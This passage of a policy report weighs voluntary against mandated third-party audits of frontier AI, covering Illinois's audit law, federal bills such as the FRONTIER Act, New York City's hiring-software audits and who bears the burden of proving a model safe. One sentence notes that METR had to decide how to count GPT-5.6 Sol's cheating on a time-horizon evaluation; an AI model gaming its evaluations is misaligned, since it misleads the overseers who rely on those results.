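The trade body CTA worried that a company could break the law because it couldn't find a qualified auditor. Legislators could excuse companies that had searched and failed, but the EU's code already has a similar exception, and it may be too easy to use.

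Another trade association, NetChoice (2026), warned that audits against undefined standards become "theater". An auditor can't certify "meaningful human oversight", for example, if nobody has specified what "meaningful" requires. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that Illinois only requires auditors to check whether a company follows its own framework, and that the 2028 start leaves time to develop methods. That is a fair answer, but it relies on giving auditors a narrower task. The centre itself complains that some frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could test.

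A precise legal standard has a different problem, because it may rely on a bad test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If Congress had passed a law in 2025 that delayed any model with a 50% time horizon above 100 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed would have depended on how METR counted its cheating. Congress could avoid writing a bad test into law by requiring access and letting an agency choose the tests, but that would give officials more discretion.

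On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, mainly because of the discretion the bill allowed. Roll Call reports that he thought it gave too much authority to the board and the department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Since one objection is enough to block such a request, the episode doesn't show how a vote would have gone.

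The June order against Anthropic makes this worry understandable, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because officials used their discretion even though no mandate was in place. Third Way says a government veto over releases is "already the status quo" and wants a statute to tie it to evidence and procedure. It concedes that the White House could interfere with an agency that had the power to block models. One possible safeguard is to involve the courts when the government wants to block a release, which Senate negotiators were considering, according to Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Judges could stop an abusive order, though they might also delay a justified one. And unless Congress also restricted the export controls, a company could pass its safety review and still receive an order like the one against Anthropic.

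A review can also be slow. Third Way acknowledges this and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Warner's 45 days seem short by comparison. They would take up about a quarter of a six-month development cycle and could overlap with the company's own testing.

### Does voluntary assessment prepare for a law or delay one?

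Defenders of voluntary assessment often say that it rightly comes before a legal requirement, because it lets companies and assessors try out methods, find out which ones work, and train the people who would later be needed to carry out a law. Critics reply that companies volunteer to prevent such a law from ever being passed.

Some evidence supports the defenders. When Weiser needed to show that Illinois could find auditors, he could point to specialist evaluators, whose field had grown largely through voluntary work. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most experience of outside assessors, also supported the law. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes Anthropic's claim to have been the first AI lab to back it. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026)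 opposed it. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) asked the governor to strike out the audit section if he wouldn't veto the whole bill. Google and Meta have both belonged to NetChoice and CCIA, but a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

In September OpenAI went further and supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Self-interest may explain some of it, since a mandate makes rivals pay for assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI already undergo. Supporting Illinois's audit requirement was also easy for Anthropic, because it demands much less than Anthropic already gives METR.

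The critics also have evidence. The Next Web calls the voluntary testing agreements "a prophylactic against oversight", a way to show cooperation before Congress could demand it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators originally passed required audits, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says industry heavily influenced those negotiations.

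The clearest example came on the day of the White House accord, the same day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. After lunch with Trump and the technology executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to any legislation and pointed instead to the industry's statement of principles, with its "layers of internal and external review". Johnson, at least, seems to have treated the voluntary promise as a reason not to hurry.

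But Congress was moving slowly before the accord existed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election. When Cruz objected, he said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and he did not defend self-regulation.

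One obstacle is a dispute over state laws that has little to do with voluntary assessment. Cruz wants any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, while the groups behind the September letter asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. A federal mandate could therefore leave companies with less to do if it replaced the Illinois audit with something weaker.

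Some supporters of legislation want a voluntary agreement as well. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to slow development, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a mandate can achieve. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated tools to choose job candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination, but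 the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a bad ratio.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The rest may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Each employer in effect decides whether its own tool does so, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results had decided that the law didn't apply to them.

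Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and heard that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Enforcement was also weak. The city relied largely on complaints, and New York's state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

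A law on frontier AI should avoid some of these problems. There are few large developers, and Illinois defines them by revenue and computing power, so a missing audit would be easy to notice. But a company that sets its own danger thresholds could exempt a model from the strictest parts of its framework, much as a New York employer can exempt its own tool. A regulator that waits for complaints would also receive few, because the people who know most about a developer's internal models are its employees.

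### Designs between a promise and a mandate

Under a "comply or explain" rule, a company can refuse an assessment but has to give its reasons in public. Companies listed in London already report this way on Britain's corporate governance code. For AI developers, the rule would show who had not been assessed, which the theory of voluntary disclosure depends on people being able to see. It would also accommodate developers with a good reason for not being assessed, such as a small one that couldn't find an assessor. But a company can give a meaningless explanation, so somebody would need the power to reject bad ones.

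Legislators can also offer legal protection in return for certification. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let developers use a certificate from an approved private body as a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. This could persuade a company that would otherwise lose money on an assessment. In the earlier worked example, the company lost $1 million by volunteering, so it would come out ahead if the certificate saved it more than that in expected damages. But the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to be careful. If the certifier is lenient, the public loses that protection in exchange for a poor assessment. A safer version would withdraw the defence from any company that hid evidence from the certifier.

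Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina has suggested a looser approach, in which companies work out their own rules and obtain a certificate like those for quality management systems. The chemical industry's experience is discouraging, because certifying its management systems had no measurable effect on pollution.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a full mandate. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits. Government-licensed private firms, called independent verification organisations, would check developers' claims and procedures. According to Third Way, a firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This power would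 cover the internal models that Third Way's own proposal misses.

Third Way sees two flaws in this design. The developers pay the firms, which could turn them into rubber stamps, and nobody has to decide before a release whether it should go ahead. Congress could fix the payment problem with a central fund and randomly assigned auditors, as in Gujarat. Fixing the second flaw would require a body able to make that decision. Third Way wants CAISI's budget raised from about $15 million a year to at least $100 million, whether it reviews the models itself or supports private firms.

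### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to both voluntary and compulsory assessment. They argue that both let a company continue until someone else shows that its model is dangerous. They think the company should have to prove that its work is safe before it proceeds, because leading experts have warned of catastrophe and disagree about how likely it is.

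The choice matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Out of 100 models, for example, assessors might show that 70 are safe and five are dangerous, but be unable to tell whether the other 25 are safe.

| Rule | Models released |
|---|---|
| Voluntary assessment | Up to 100, since the company decides |
| Release unless an official shows danger | 95 |
| Release only if the developer shows safety | 70 |

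The FRONTIER Act resembles the middle row, because the Secretary has to act to stop a model. A mandate can therefore leave the burden of proof unchanged. CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* describes a stricter bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would bar developers from deploying high-risk models without submitting safety data to a federal programme, but it wouldn't require them to prove the models are safe.

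Supporters of assessment reply that most products start out legal, and that legislators need evidence and working tests before they can reverse the burden. American drug law changed in this way. From 1938 a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety, but could start selling after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. Congress didn't require FDA approval before sale, or proof that the drug worked, until 1962. The campaigners could point out that both changes followed disasters. A poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and thalidomide later caused thousands of birth defects abroad.

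The reply is stronger on the practical need for a way to tell safe models from dangerous ones, whoever has the burden of proof. Assessors are among the few people trying to develop one. OpenAI's plan to have outsiders challenge its safety cases at least starts with the company's own argument that its risks are under control. But the UK's AI Security Institute won't call any model safe based on its tests, so a law requiring proof today could put every frontier model among the 25. The law would then amount to a ban, which some of the campaigners openly want.
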